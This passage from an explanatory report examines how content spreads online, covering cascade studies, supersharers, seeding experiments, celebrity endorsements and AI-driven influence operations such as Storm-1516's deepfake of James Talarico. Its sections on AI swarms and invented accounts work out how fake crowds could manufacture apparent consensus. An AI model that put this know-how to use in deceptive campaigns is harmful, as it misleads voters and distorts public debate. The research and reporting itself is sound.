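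In an experiment on the Huffington Post, an advertising agency bought about 30,000 views in total for seven adverts and made them easy to share. Sharing and free publicity brought another 188,669 views, although no advert reached the threshold *R* of 1. A single advert, with an *R* of 0.97, got 140,088 of those extra views. Watts and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict which content will spread this well. In a contest they describe, a roomful of experts failed to predict which of 60 websites would attract the most views. A group with a language model could try more pieces of content, though each would still need an initial audience.

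Large cascades don't require an *R* above 1 either. Goel and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of 25 million accounts, in which most had few followers and a handful had up to a million. The simulation came closest to the Twitter data when *R* was about 0.5, meaning that a typical reshare produced about half of another. Most simulated posts stopped spreading at once, but a few happened to reach an account with an enormous following and grew large. The model didn't reproduce the full variety of cascade shapes on Twitter, so 0.5 is a rough estimate at best. But it shows how one reshare by someone with an enormous following can matter more than hundreds of others. A campaign may still not gain by choosing such people as its first recipients, because they have to agree to share the post.

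### False news and person-to-person sharing

False stories seem to spread more easily than true ones. The best-known study, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017 of claims checked by six fact-checking organisations. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False cascades had longer retweet chains and higher structural virality, and the differences between true and false stories were largest for politics.

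False stories spread further than true ones on Twitter even though the people who spread them had fewer followers on average, were less active and had joined more recently. After controlling for these differences between the original posters, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false story was 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally. False stories differed more than true ones from what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust, but the researchers do not claim that novelty caused the sharing.

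The false cascades in the earlier study had longer chains because they were larger, and they were larger because people were more willing to pass them on. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false cascades of equal size. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by the shape of their cascades, according to Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). The longer chains are therefore not evidence that false news travels by a special route, from person to person, while true news relies on broadcasts.

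When Juul and Ugander applied the method to videos, images, news and petitions, these still differed in structure at equal sizes, so the match in shape between true and false news is not just a result of the method. Petitions therefore seem to spread differently from videos, while false news spreads in the same way as true news but with a higher *R*.

How much a higher *R* matters depends on where it starts. If a true story has an *R* of 0.2 and a false one is 70 per cent more shareable, its *R* is 0.34, and the same first wave leads to about 21 per cent more reshares in total. If the true story's *R* is 0.5, the false one's is 0.85 and the total more than triples. Falsehood is therefore a modest advantage for an ordinary post and a large one for a post that people already want to share. (The first wave would probably be larger too, since the original poster's followers would also find the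 story more shareable.)

Vosoughi and colleagues could study only stories that had been fact-checked, and fact-checkers may choose true and false stories for different reasons. To test for this, three students checked another 13,240 cascades that fact-checkers had not covered, and the results were nearly identical. The findings still cover only the spread of claims through retweets on Twitter. A true report that millions of people read on a newspaper's website but never retweeted would appear in these data not to have spread.

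The strongest evidence that online content doesn't spread only by broadcast comes from Facebook. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) mapped the spread of about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. According to Northeastern University, they counted posts as misinformation if outside fact-checkers had rated them false. Most other content spread mainly through Pages, the public profiles from which organisations and celebrities post to many followers at once. Misinformation reached millions while depending much more on a small number of very active people and long chains of personal sharing.

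So a message can reach a mass audience without a large broadcaster, and any account of AI persuasion limited to famous relayers will miss such cases. Spreading this way may also take longer. On Facebook, misinformation spread more slowly than other content, whereas on Twitter it spread faster. González-Bailón and colleagues attribute the slower spread partly to who shared the misinformation and how, and partly to periods of aggressive moderation before the election. Moderation may also have affected the shape of the cascades. If a platform acts quickly against large Pages that post false stories, much of the misinformation that remains will be what individuals pass to one another.

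In that case, false stories on Facebook resembled the petitions on Twitter because both had few large broadcasters and grew through longer chains. How a post spreads would depend on who was willing and able to broadcast it as well as on the post itself. The group's chart might circulate among annoyed drivers for weeks and then gain most of its audience in an afternoon, when the radio host noticed it.

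### The few accounts that share most false news

Some people share far more content than others. *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Grinberg et al., 2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records. About 16 of these people, or 0.1 per cent, shared nearly 80 per cent of the links to fake news sites, and 1 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of exposure. Exposure to the Russian accounts in the same election was similarly concentrated.

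Because sixteen people are too few to describe with confidence, *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 664,391 registered voters. It found that 2,107 "supersharers", 0.3 per cent of the panel, shared 80 per cent of the fake news. Women, older people and registered Republicans were overrepresented among them. The study found no sign that the supersharers used software to automate their posts. They seemed to reach their enormous volume by retweeting manually, over and over.

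These few accounts, called superspreaders, are responsible for a very large share of the circulation of some kind of content. The term describes how much somebody shares, while "elite" describes a person's power or the size of their audience. A retired driver who reposts 80 attacks on the charge every day to 300 followers could be a superspreader in the city's debate. The transport minister would be an elite even if she never posted about it. A president who constantly shares false stories with millions of followers would be both.

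A large share of the posts can reach a small share of the people. About 2,000 supersharers, most of them unknown, reached 5.2 per cent of the registered voters on Twitter. That is a large audience for so few people, but around 95 per cent of those voters were outside their reach. The retired driver's 80 daily posts give his 300 followers a combined 24,000 chances a day to see an attack on the charge, yet they reach at most 300 people. Many of those followers probably follow him because they already agree. One post by the minister could reach more undecided residents than the driver's posts do in a year.

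Both studies identified fake news by the website it came from, so they would have missed false claims that politicians made in their own words or that respected newspapers repeated. They also covered only accounts that the researchers could match to American voters, which leaves out foreign operations and most automated accounts. Still, the concentration among real voters is striking and gives platforms a small number of accounts to act on.

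AI might add less to superspreading than you might expect from the figures. Someone who reshares all day presumably already has more stories than they have time to share, so AI-written stories would mostly replace others they would have shared anyway. AI would add more if its stories were more shareable, or if people could have software reshare for them.

### How AI-made posts spread

Few studies have measured how AI-made posts spread. The largest, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), analysed 82,076 misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter) from January 2023 to January 2025. Each post had received a Community Note, a user-written correction that appears publicly only if people with different views rate it helpful. The researchers used a language model to classify the notes and identified 6,024 posts, about 7 per cent, that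 note writers had described as containing AI-generated material.

The AI-made posts averaged 17 per cent more reposts, 48 per cent more likes and 40 per cent more impressions (the number of times X showed them to somebody). When Drolsbach and colleagues compared posts with similar topics, tone, media and authors, the AI-made posts still had 16 per cent more reposts, 19 per cent more likes and 12 per cent more impressions.

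Accounts that shared misleading AI-made posts had 596,041 followers on average, compared with 881,884 for accounts that shared other misleading posts. A few huge accounts probably raise both averages, but we can't learn much from the sample about newly created accounts with a few dozen followers.

Much of this material was also poorly suited to political persuasion. Nearly a fifth of the AI-made posts were about entertainment, about twice the share among other posts, and a smaller share were about politics. The model that classified the posts rated 77 per cent of the AI-made ones as hardly believable, against 62 per cent of the rest. Less believable posts also tended to get more likes and impressions. People may have shared many of them as jokes or curiosities, in which case reposts are weak evidence that the posts changed anyone's mind.

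"More viral" can also mean either that more people saw a post or that those who saw it were more likely to repost it. In the simple averages, impressions rose by more than reposts, so the AI-made posts got about 17 per cent fewer reposts per impression. With the statistical controls, they got about 3 per cent more. X showed these posts to more people, but there is little sign that the people who saw them were much more likely to repost them. The two effects are hard to separate, because reposts create impressions and an algorithm may promote posts that get many likes.

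How the posts entered the sample matters even more. Together they had over 168 billion impressions, or about two million each, so nearly all the evidence concerns posts that were already successful enough for users to write and rate a correction. An AI-made post that nobody noticed would not be in the sample. Drolsbach and colleagues can therefore compare widely seen AI-made posts with other widely seen misleading posts, but they cannot estimate how likely an AI-made post is to become widely seen. That likelihood matters most for a group planning to publish 50,000 posts.

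Studies of election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people, have the same difficulty. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement Around the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) collected 231 examples from an incident database, fact-checkers and news alerts. Engagement surged in the days before major campaign events, and nearly two-thirds of the deepfakes appeared on six days in August, shortly before the Democratic convention. This suggests that deepfakes get the most engagement when people are already paying attention to politics. However, the sample contains only reported deepfakes, and the timing alone can't show that the events caused the engagement.

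Even if AI caused the whole 16 per cent difference in reposts on X, its effect would be small compared with the effect of audience size. The group has 10,000 followers, and its chart, with an *R* of 0.1, would go from 111 reshares to about 129. The radio host would get 1,111 reshares with a chart made without AI.

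## A few well-connected people or many ordinary accounts

In that comparison, the radio host beats the group only by having ten times as many followers. Winning over the host may still not be the best plan, because there is only one host, who may refuse, while the city has many thousands of ordinary residents who could each pass the chart to a few others.

Marketers and economists use the term "seeding" for choosing who receives a message first. Researchers have compared well-connected and ordinary people as seeds using computer simulations, Twitter data and field experiments. AI adds another option, which is to create fake accounts that pose as ordinary people.

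### A mass of easily influenced people

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, used simulations to examine the popular idea that a small, unusually influential minority drives changes in public opinion. No real people took part. Their basic model works as follows:

1. Each of 10,000 simulated people starts with option A and may switch to option B.
2. Each person influences some number of others, chosen at random. The top 10 per cent by this number are the "influentials".
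3. Each person has a threshold, *φ*. If *b* is the share of their contacts who have already switched, they switch when *b ≥ φ*.
4. One person switches. Anybody whose threshold this meets switches next, which may push others past their own thresholds, and so on until nobody else changes.

In the main example the average threshold is 0.18, or 18 per cent. A resident with that threshold who listens to five people switches as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent. A resident with the same threshold who listens to six people does not switch after only one, because one in six is about 17 per cent. Watts and Dodds call people who switch after a single contact early adopters.

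A cascade can become large only if there are enough early adopters, with enough links between them, to carry the change through the whole network. More cautious people then follow once several of their contacts have switched. In this model, people who influence many others also listen to many others, so a single contact who switches rarely persuades them, and the change has to spread mainly through people who are easy to influence.

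The number of connections also matters. If people have too few, the change soon runs out of people to reach. If they have too many, one convert is too small a share of anyone's contacts to sway them. Large cascades happen only between these extremes, where almost anyone can start one. When the average person influenced three others, an influential person influenced about six but started cascades that were barely larger than average. Watts and Dodds compare a cascade to a forest fire, whose size depends much more on the wind and the dryness of the wood than on the spark.

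They then changed their assumptions to favor influentials. In one version, the most influential person influenced 119 others, about 40 times the average. Where large cascades were only just possible, the top tenth of people started cascades over ten times as large as average, though they directly influenced only about six times as many people. But cascades were less successful overall, because most of the early adopters needed to spread the change influenced fewer people than before. In another version, each contact had an independent chance of converting someone, as with an infection. Well-connected people were easier to convert in this version, but they still started only slightly larger cascades than anyone else.

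The model excludes media figures such as Oprah Winfrey, who are among the people a campaign would most like to recruit. Watts and Dodds knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a campaign must find the best-informed neighbour on every street, but it doesn't show that the radio host, who has 90,000 listeners, is unimportant.

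### Why individual successes are hard to predict

Watts later worked on *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011), a study of real Twitter users, some of whom had millions of followers. The study tracked 74 million links that 1.6 million users posted over two months in 2009. It used each person's followers and first-month record to predict how far that person's links would spread in the second month.

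The number of followers a user had, and how often those followers had reposted the user's earlier links, helped predict how widely the user's links would spread. Users in the most successful group had at least 1,870 followers, who had reposted their earlier links at least 6.2 times on average. Each link from this group led to about 8.7 further posts on average.

The predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in group averages but only 34% of the variation among individual users. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many of its young drivers will crash this year without knowing which ones. Large cascades were so rare that most people with many followers and past successes still didn't start one.

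This is compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that posts that spread widely usually have a big broadcaster behind them, even though most posts by big broadcasters don't spread nearly as widely.

Bakshy and colleagues also paid people to rate a sample of the linked pages, of which 795 were usable. Pages that raters found more interesting spread further on average, but adding the ratings didn't improve the predictions. The sample was small, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

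The researchers recommend using many people at once and relying on their average effect. To see which people would give the best value, they assumed that everyone charges one cent per follower for a post, plus a fixed cost to recruit each person.

- With no recruitment cost, the least influential users, who had about 14 followers each, produced over 15 times as much spread per dollar as the most influential.
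- At $100 per recruit, people of roughly average influence were still the best value.
- At $1,000 per recruit, the most influential users were the best value. A thousand dollars adds little to the $10,000 that someone with a million followers would charge, but it is thousands of times the 14 cents that the smallest accounts would charge.

If AI makes it cheaper to find and approach ordinary people, it should therefore favour using many of them over a few well-connected people. However, these figures describe real users with followers, and a newly invented account has none. The study is also observational. Users chose what to post, and people who follow each other may post the same link because they share interests. Bakshy and colleagues call their conclusions hypotheses for experiments to test.

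### What happened when researchers chose the seeds

Two large field experiments in India tested whether it matters which people, or "seeds", receive information first. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) describes how to find good seeds without mapping a whole village's friendships, by asking a few villagers whom they would tell if they wanted everyone to hear some news.

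In each of 213 villages in Karnataka, the researchers told three or five households about a promotion. Anyone who called a free number would win cash or a mobile phone. People had no reason to keep it secret, because one person's prize didn't reduce anyone else's chances. Depending on the village, the first households were chosen at random, belonged to respected elders, or had been nominated by other villagers as good at spreading news.

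The second experiment lasted a year and covered 521 villages in Haryana. The researchers asked six people in each village to be ambassadors for monthly vaccination camps and sent them regular reminders to spread the word. They chose the ambassadors at random in some villages and, in others, chose people whom villagers had nominated as good at spreading news, trustworthy, or both.

| First recipients | Calls per village, Karnataka | Children vaccinated per camp, Haryana |
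|---|---|---|
| Random households | 8.1 | 18.1 |
| Village elders | 6.9 | Not tested |
| Nominated spreaders of news | 11.7 | 23.0 |

The Haryana result is the more important of the two because the study measured vaccinations, which take more effort than a free call. Nominated spreaders brought in about five more children per camp, an increase of 27 per cent, although this was only just statistically significant. Results for trusted ambassadors fell between those for random people and nominated spreaders, and the researchers could not clearly distinguish them from either.

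In Karnataka, the difference between nominated and random households could easily have been chance. Banerjee and colleagues found stronger evidence when they compared villages. Those where at least one nominated person happened to be among the first recipients produced 65 per cent more calls than those where none was. The elders did no better than random households, though they may have thought the promotion too frivolous to mention. Status was therefore a poor guide to who would spread this kind of news.

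One Karnataka village produced 106 calls, more than ten times the average, because a recipient made posters. The researchers left it out of the main analysis because they wanted to study word of mouth. For a campaign, it shows that broadcasting a message can do far more than choosing the right people to tell.

Good seeds thus improved results by roughly a quarter to two-thirds in these villages. A campaign might get the same improvement by recruiting more people. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) study this possibility with a mathematical model in which everyone who receives a message has a fixed chance of passing it to each contact. They show that, across a broad range of random networks, either a slightly larger group of randomly chosen seeds spreads the message further than the best possible smaller group, or even the best group doesn't spread it far. Simulations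 on real networks support the result. Stanford GSB's *Are Influencers Overrated?* gives an example from an earlier version of the paper, in which seven random seeds reach about as many people as five ideal ones.

Suppose a message spreads so readily that it will reach most of a network once it enters the main cluster of connected people, and a random seed has a 40 per cent chance of getting it there. The chance that seven random seeds all fail is 0.6⁷, or about 3 per cent. Perfectly chosen seeds could do only slightly better, and once one seed has succeeded, the others mostly reach people who would have received the message anyway.

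This reasoning assumes that the message keeps spreading. In response to an early draft, Banerjee and colleagues objected that the reasoning also assumes plenty of time, many seeds and people who need to hear the message only once. They found none of these assumptions plausible in the villages they studied. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) adds that the early result is an average over random networks and covers only large cascades.

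Ordinary online posts fall into the second case because few spread far beyond their first audience, so seven random residents can't replace a host with 90,000 listeners. The result is more relevant to a rumour or petition that people already want to share. A group spreading one of these could do without detailed information about who knows whom, which is also unreliable for forecasting. Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2024) show that even a tiny error in the map of a network leads to underestimates of how many people a message will reach.

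### Celebrity tweets about vaccination

Unlike these studies, *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) separates a famous person's audience from their credibility. Its experiment in Indonesia had celebrities and unknown people send the same kinds of message. 46 celebrities and organisations, with 11 million followers in total, let the researchers post up to 33 tweets about vaccination from their accounts in 2015 and 2016. So did 1,032 ordinary people, mostly students, with an average of 511 followers. The researchers drew the tweets at random from 550 that the health ministry had approved.

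Sometimes a celebrity's account posted its own tweet, and sometimes it retweeted one from an ordinary participant. The experiment relied on the fact that Twitter showed people who received a retweet only the tweet's author and the account that had passed it to them. If a fan retweeted a celebrity's own tweet, the fan's followers saw the celebrity's name. If the celebrity had retweeted a student participant's tweet and the fan then passed it on, the fan's followers saw the student's name and didn't know that a celebrity was involved.

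People gave 72 per cent more likes and retweets to messages that visibly came from a celebrity than to messages that did not. The feed was chronological, so an algorithm could not have produced this difference by promoting celebrities. The result was similar when the researchers also controlled which messages fans retweeted, so fans' choice of messages is unlikely to explain it.

The celebrities' own followers responded even more strongly to authorship, and were three times as likely to like or retweet something the celebrity had written as something the celebrity had passed on from an ordinary user. For the driving charge, this suggests that the radio host would get the chart much more engagement by presenting it as the host's own point than by reposting it from an unknown account. Presenting it that way would also remove the last visible link to the group that made the chart.

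Adding a source reduced retweets by 27 per cent. Alatas and colleagues suggest that a sourced claim may seem less novel. The result fits the suspicion that the careful evidence that helps a chatbot in conversation may not help a post spread.

The effect on what people knew was much smaller. The researchers telephoned followers after some celebrities had tweeted and before the rest had. About 15 extra tweets over a month made people 21 per cent more likely to know the campaign's hashtag and 4 per cent more likely to know that the vaccines were made in Indonesia. The campaign did not improve their knowledge of three other facts. People reported more vaccinations among their friends, relatives and neighbours, but the study found no effect on their own vaccination decisions, though it could have missed a substantial one. The study is strong evidence that a famous name makes people pass a message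 on, but only suggestive evidence that the message changes what they believe or do.

### When one voice is not enough

People may share a joke after seeing it once, but wait until others have put up signs opposing a driving charge before putting one in their own front window. The sociologist Damon Centola calls the second kind of spread complex contagion, in which people adopt something only after several of their contacts have. In simple contagion, one contact can be enough.

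In this example, ten households live in a row. Each knows the two nearest households on each side, and all ten follow the same celebrity, who does not follow them. The table shows how many households end up with a sign in the window when each needs to see one contact put up a sign first, and when each needs to see two.

| Who starts | Signs if one contact is enough | Signs if people need two |
|---|---|---|
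| The celebrity alone | 10 | 0 |
| Houses 1 and 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Houses 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 |
| The celebrity and house 1 | 10 | 10 |

If one contact is enough, it doesn't matter who starts. If people need two, the celebrity convinces nobody despite reaching everybody, because each household has still seen only one person put up a sign. Houses 1 and 2 succeed because house 3 knows them both. House 4 then knows houses 2 and 3, and the signs continue along the street. Houses 1 and 10 are too far apart to share a neighbour. The last row shows that the celebrity can still be useful as one contact among several.

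Complex contagion therefore favours a cluster of peers over a single famous person, but only for things people hesitate over. The evidence from the Indonesian tweets is weaker than it first appears. An earlier version of *When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) reported that people who received a message from two sources were twice as likely to retweet it as people who received it from one. A third source raised this to 2.5 times, and further sources added little. The paper describes this pattern as consistent with complex contagion.

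However, simple contagion would produce nearly the same doubling. If each exposure independently has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a retweet, two exposures have a 1.99 per cent chance. A second exposure that added more than the first would be clear evidence of a threshold, and the third exposure added less. Retweeting is also easy and carries little social risk. Watts and Dodds cite a laboratory experiment in which people did behave as if they had a threshold of one half, but the experimenters had rewarded them for predicting what most of their group would choose.

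### AI accounts that imitate a crowd

If people look for several voices before changing their minds, AI could supply them. Suppose a resident hears from ten people about the driving charge, one of whom opposes it, and will turn against it once 30 per cent of them have. If a celebrity also opposes it, the share rises to two in eleven, or 18 per cent. If the resident instead hears from three invented accounts that seem to be local drivers opposed to the charge, the share rises to four in thirteen, or 31 per cent, and the resident turns against it.

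For someone with a hundred contacts, ten of them opposed, it would take 29 invented accounts to have the same effect. Invented accounts should therefore matter most in small discussions and on new subjects, where few real people have spoken. The calculation also assumes that the resident gives an unfamiliar account as much weight as someone they know, which is doubtful.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about this kind of deception on a large scale in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same text on a schedule, which made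 them easier to detect and less convincing as a crowd.

The main danger the paper describes is "synthetic consensus". People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and a hundred people who agree are good evidence only if they reached their views independently. A swarm could make one operator look like a hundred independent people in many communities at once. Its accounts wouldn't need to be prominent, and the paper suggests they could work at the edges of social networks, where early mobilisation often begins.

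Schroeder and colleagues describe what could happen, and they call the harms conditional. They cite the Russian accounts of 2016 as an example of a human-run operation with limits that AI might remove. AI could make such posts cheaper and more varied. But the Russian posts mostly reached people who were already committed, and a more convincing crowd of accounts would have the same problem unless undecided people saw its posts.

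The best evidence from human subjects on false crowds comes from *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*. Some disinformation campaigns have many accounts post identical text, known online as copypasta. The researchers took such messages from recent American campaigns and had a language model reword them so that they kept their meaning but no longer looked like copies. They tested both the copypasta and the reworded messages, which they called AIPasta, on a nationally representative sample of 1,200 Americans.

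Compared with a control group, people who saw AIPasta thought that more of the public agreed with the false claims, especially if they knew little about the story beforehand. They were also more willing to share the messages and remembered the claims better. The copied messages had weaker effects on these measures.

Believing that a claim is popular is different from believing the claim. The experiment found an increase in actual belief among Republican participants, a narrower result than the one for perceived consensus. A person can conclude that most of the city opposes the driving charge and still support it, though they might become less willing to say so, and their silence would make the false majority look more real. The experiment did not test whether this happens. It also showed participants the messages directly, so it can't show how often people would come across such a crowd online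 or how long the impression would last.

### Simulated networks of AI agents

Researchers can't ethically release a swarm on a real city, so some have simulated whole networks instead. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) took the pattern of connections from five small Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts and put a language model agent in each position. The agent in the most-followed position had instructions to argue for a policy statement, and in half of the runs a second agent argued against it. The others could post, comment, like and repost for ten rounds, and after each round the researchers measured their views on a scale from 0 to 1.

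The 4,400 runs used 55 policy statements and four models from 2024 and 2025. With a single persuader, 69 to 83 per cent of the other agents moved noticeably towards its position in the four sparser networks, but only 22 to 52 per cent did in the densest one. This resembles Watts and Dodds's finding that one person has difficulty influencing people who have many contacts. But only one of the five networks was dense, and it may have differed from the others in ways besides density.

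When two persuaders competed, the agents tended to finish close to the view the underlying model held before any discussion. Seeing a persuader's own posts was associated with a total shift of roughly 0.16 to 0.32 over a run. Seeing posts relayed by other agents was associated with a much smaller total shift, at most about 0.05 for the opposing persuader and less for the other. With only one persuader, neither kind of exposure was consistently associated with movement, even though most agents moved.

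This result is limited evidence against the importance of relays, because the agents that relayed messages had no reputation and no history with the others, and these might be what makes a radio host or a neighbour persuasive. The researchers did not randomise who saw which posts, and they set each agent's starting opinion according to its position in the network, so the effects of opinion and position are hard to separate. They also did not compare the agents' behaviour with people's. The study is useful for anyone who runs groups of AI agents, but it is weak evidence about how an AI crowd would affect residents.

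People might also respond to AI crowds in a way that none of these simulations includes. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if feeds fill with AI-written posts, users and ranking algorithms may rely more on signs of trust that are harder to fake, such as verification badges, large followings and fame from outside the internet. Attention would then shift from ordinary accounts, real and invented, to celebrities, politicians and established news outlets. As AI crowds multiplied, each would achieve less directly, and a group would gain more from getting its chart to the radio host.

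## How AI-made propaganda has found large audiences

States, campaigns and businesses have been publishing AI-made political material for several years, and investigators have tracked how far much of it spread. The best-documented cases are influence operations, which are organised and usually covert attempts to shape public opinion, often by a state. In 2020 Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at the network analysis company Graphika, proposed the Breakout Scale, which sorts these operations by how far their material has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it.

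| Category | How far the material has travelled |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays within one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

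A community here is a group of people who share an interest and mostly follow one another. The campaign would be in category one if only committed opponents of the driving charge saw the group's chart, and only on one platform. It would reach category four if the local paper repeated the claim as fact, and category five if the radio host did.

Categories four and five require the relayed route. The scale doesn't count audiences or measure persuasion, so an operation can reach category four when a newspaper prints one fabricated article, while a video channel with millions of views may stay in category one. The scale also predates today's chatbots and has no category for a claim that a chatbot repeats to people who ask about it.

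### Operations that few people notice

Most known operations that use AI remain near the bottom of the scale. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed Russian, Chinese and pro-Indian operations for Graphika. They found that AI had made these campaigns faster and larger, but the content was still low in quality. Much of it had poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters or watermarked profile pictures. Judging by engagement figures, few real users took any notice.

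CopyCop, a Russia-linked network, uses language models to rewrite articles from real news outlets for its own imitation news sites. It set up more than 200 sites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published text. Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, built copies of the Washington Post and Fox News websites, but its material rarely got a response outside existing pro-Kremlin communities. Both used several platforms without winning over new groups, which is typical of category two.

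This evidence may make AI operations look less successful than they are, because investigators find careless operators more easily than careful ones. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mention leaked documents in which GoLaxy, a Chinese company, claims to profile users and tailor messages to them on a large scale. They had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign, though a well-run one would be hard to detect. Operations can also reach people in ways that engagement with posts doesn't measure. France's agency for foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, judged that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility even though its posts got minimal engagement.

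An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 reached a higher level on the scale by targeting news outlets instead of social media. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, then tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published them.

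The Iranians used seven invented reporters to reach category four, which CopyCop's 200 websites were designed to imitate. But the outlets were fairly small, so the stories may have had few readers. The method is older than ChatGPT. In 2016 Russia used a false persona to place articles in several independent news sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI mainly lets a small team write as seven different people in fluent English.

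### What a view count measures

Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China and attacked the West, made more than 4,500 video essays with AI-generated voiceovers. The channels gained 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say the videos failed to gain organic engagement, meaning responses from real people who had found them on their own.

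View counts can overstate how many people watched a video, and a network known as Matryoshka is probably an example. In September 2026, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) described 16 videos with a CNN logo in which fake celebrities called Democrats criminals and told people not to vote for them. The wider campaign impersonated celebrities including Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher. On 16 October, Bloomberg reported that the operators were using large numbers of bots to inflate the view counts, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

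The view counts may have been far larger than the real audience. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), an automated digest of the news coverage, cites researchers who saw posts jump to 200,000 views in their first hour and then stop gaining views. It also cites an estimate by the magazine Mother Jones that one post had probably reached only a few thousand real users. If a post with 200,000 views reached 3,000 people, using the view count in the formula for mass persuasion would overstate *R* by a factor of about 67.

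Besides bot views, view counts include repeat showings to the same person. Many of the real people counted will scroll past without watching, live in another country or have already voted.

Operators might buy fake views to make a post look popular to real users, to get the platform's algorithm to recommend it, or to impress whoever is paying them. The sudden halt at 200,000 suggests that the fake views neither attracted real users nor got the algorithm to recommend the post, since either would have kept the count rising.

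Other measures of online activity are just as easy to misread. After Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex in October 2026, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting in far-right communities abroad. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that the most-cited chart measured the traffic of Yandex's search crawler, which is unrelated to social media accounts. A Czech member of the European Parliament posted a different chart, showing activity around the German party AfD down by 56 per cent. The newspaper Le Parisien repeated his claim the next day, and together they gave it exposure that most influence operations never get. Graphika's own data did not support the claim, showing a fall of 4 per cent in a community whose Sunday posts had varied by up to 38 per cent.

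### The fake accusation against James Talarico

An AI-made fake spread widely in the last weeks of the 2026 midterm campaign. Its target was James Talarico, a former schoolteacher and the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting opened there, an X account posted two videos in which a young man claimed to be a former pupil and accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012.

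The accusation was false. The account used the name of a real former pupil, who told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the videos (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). He said Talarico had been a great teacher and had never abused him. He thought somebody had made the videos using pictures and posts from his Facebook account.

On 21 October, Graphika attributed the videos with high confidence to a Russian operation called Storm-1516 and judged them very likely to be deepfakes, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Linvill also attributed the videos to Storm-1516. He told the Associated Press that accounts sharing the new material had shared the operation's earlier work, according to the agency's report in MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting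 real people* (2026). Russia's embassy did not immediately respond to the agency and has previously denied interfering in American elections.

Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren had discovered Storm-1516 in late 2023, and Western governments link it to Russian military intelligence. VIGINUM counted 77 of its operations between August 2023 and March 2025. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) summarises the usual sequence:

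1. A throwaway account, or a paid stranger posing as a witness, posts a fake.
2. Websites dressed up as news outlets republish it as a report.
3. Russian state media, embassies and other Russian networks push it to a wider audience.

The Talarico videos began in the usual way. The account was created in September with Romania as its sign-up country, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. PolitiFact cited that finding in a fact-check, which *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026) reproduced.

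About 15 marketing bots then reposted the accusation, making it look as if people were interested. Larger political accounts picked it up, including one with more than 185,000 followers. These details come from *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, so they are less certain than the rest of the story, which research firms or major news organisations support.

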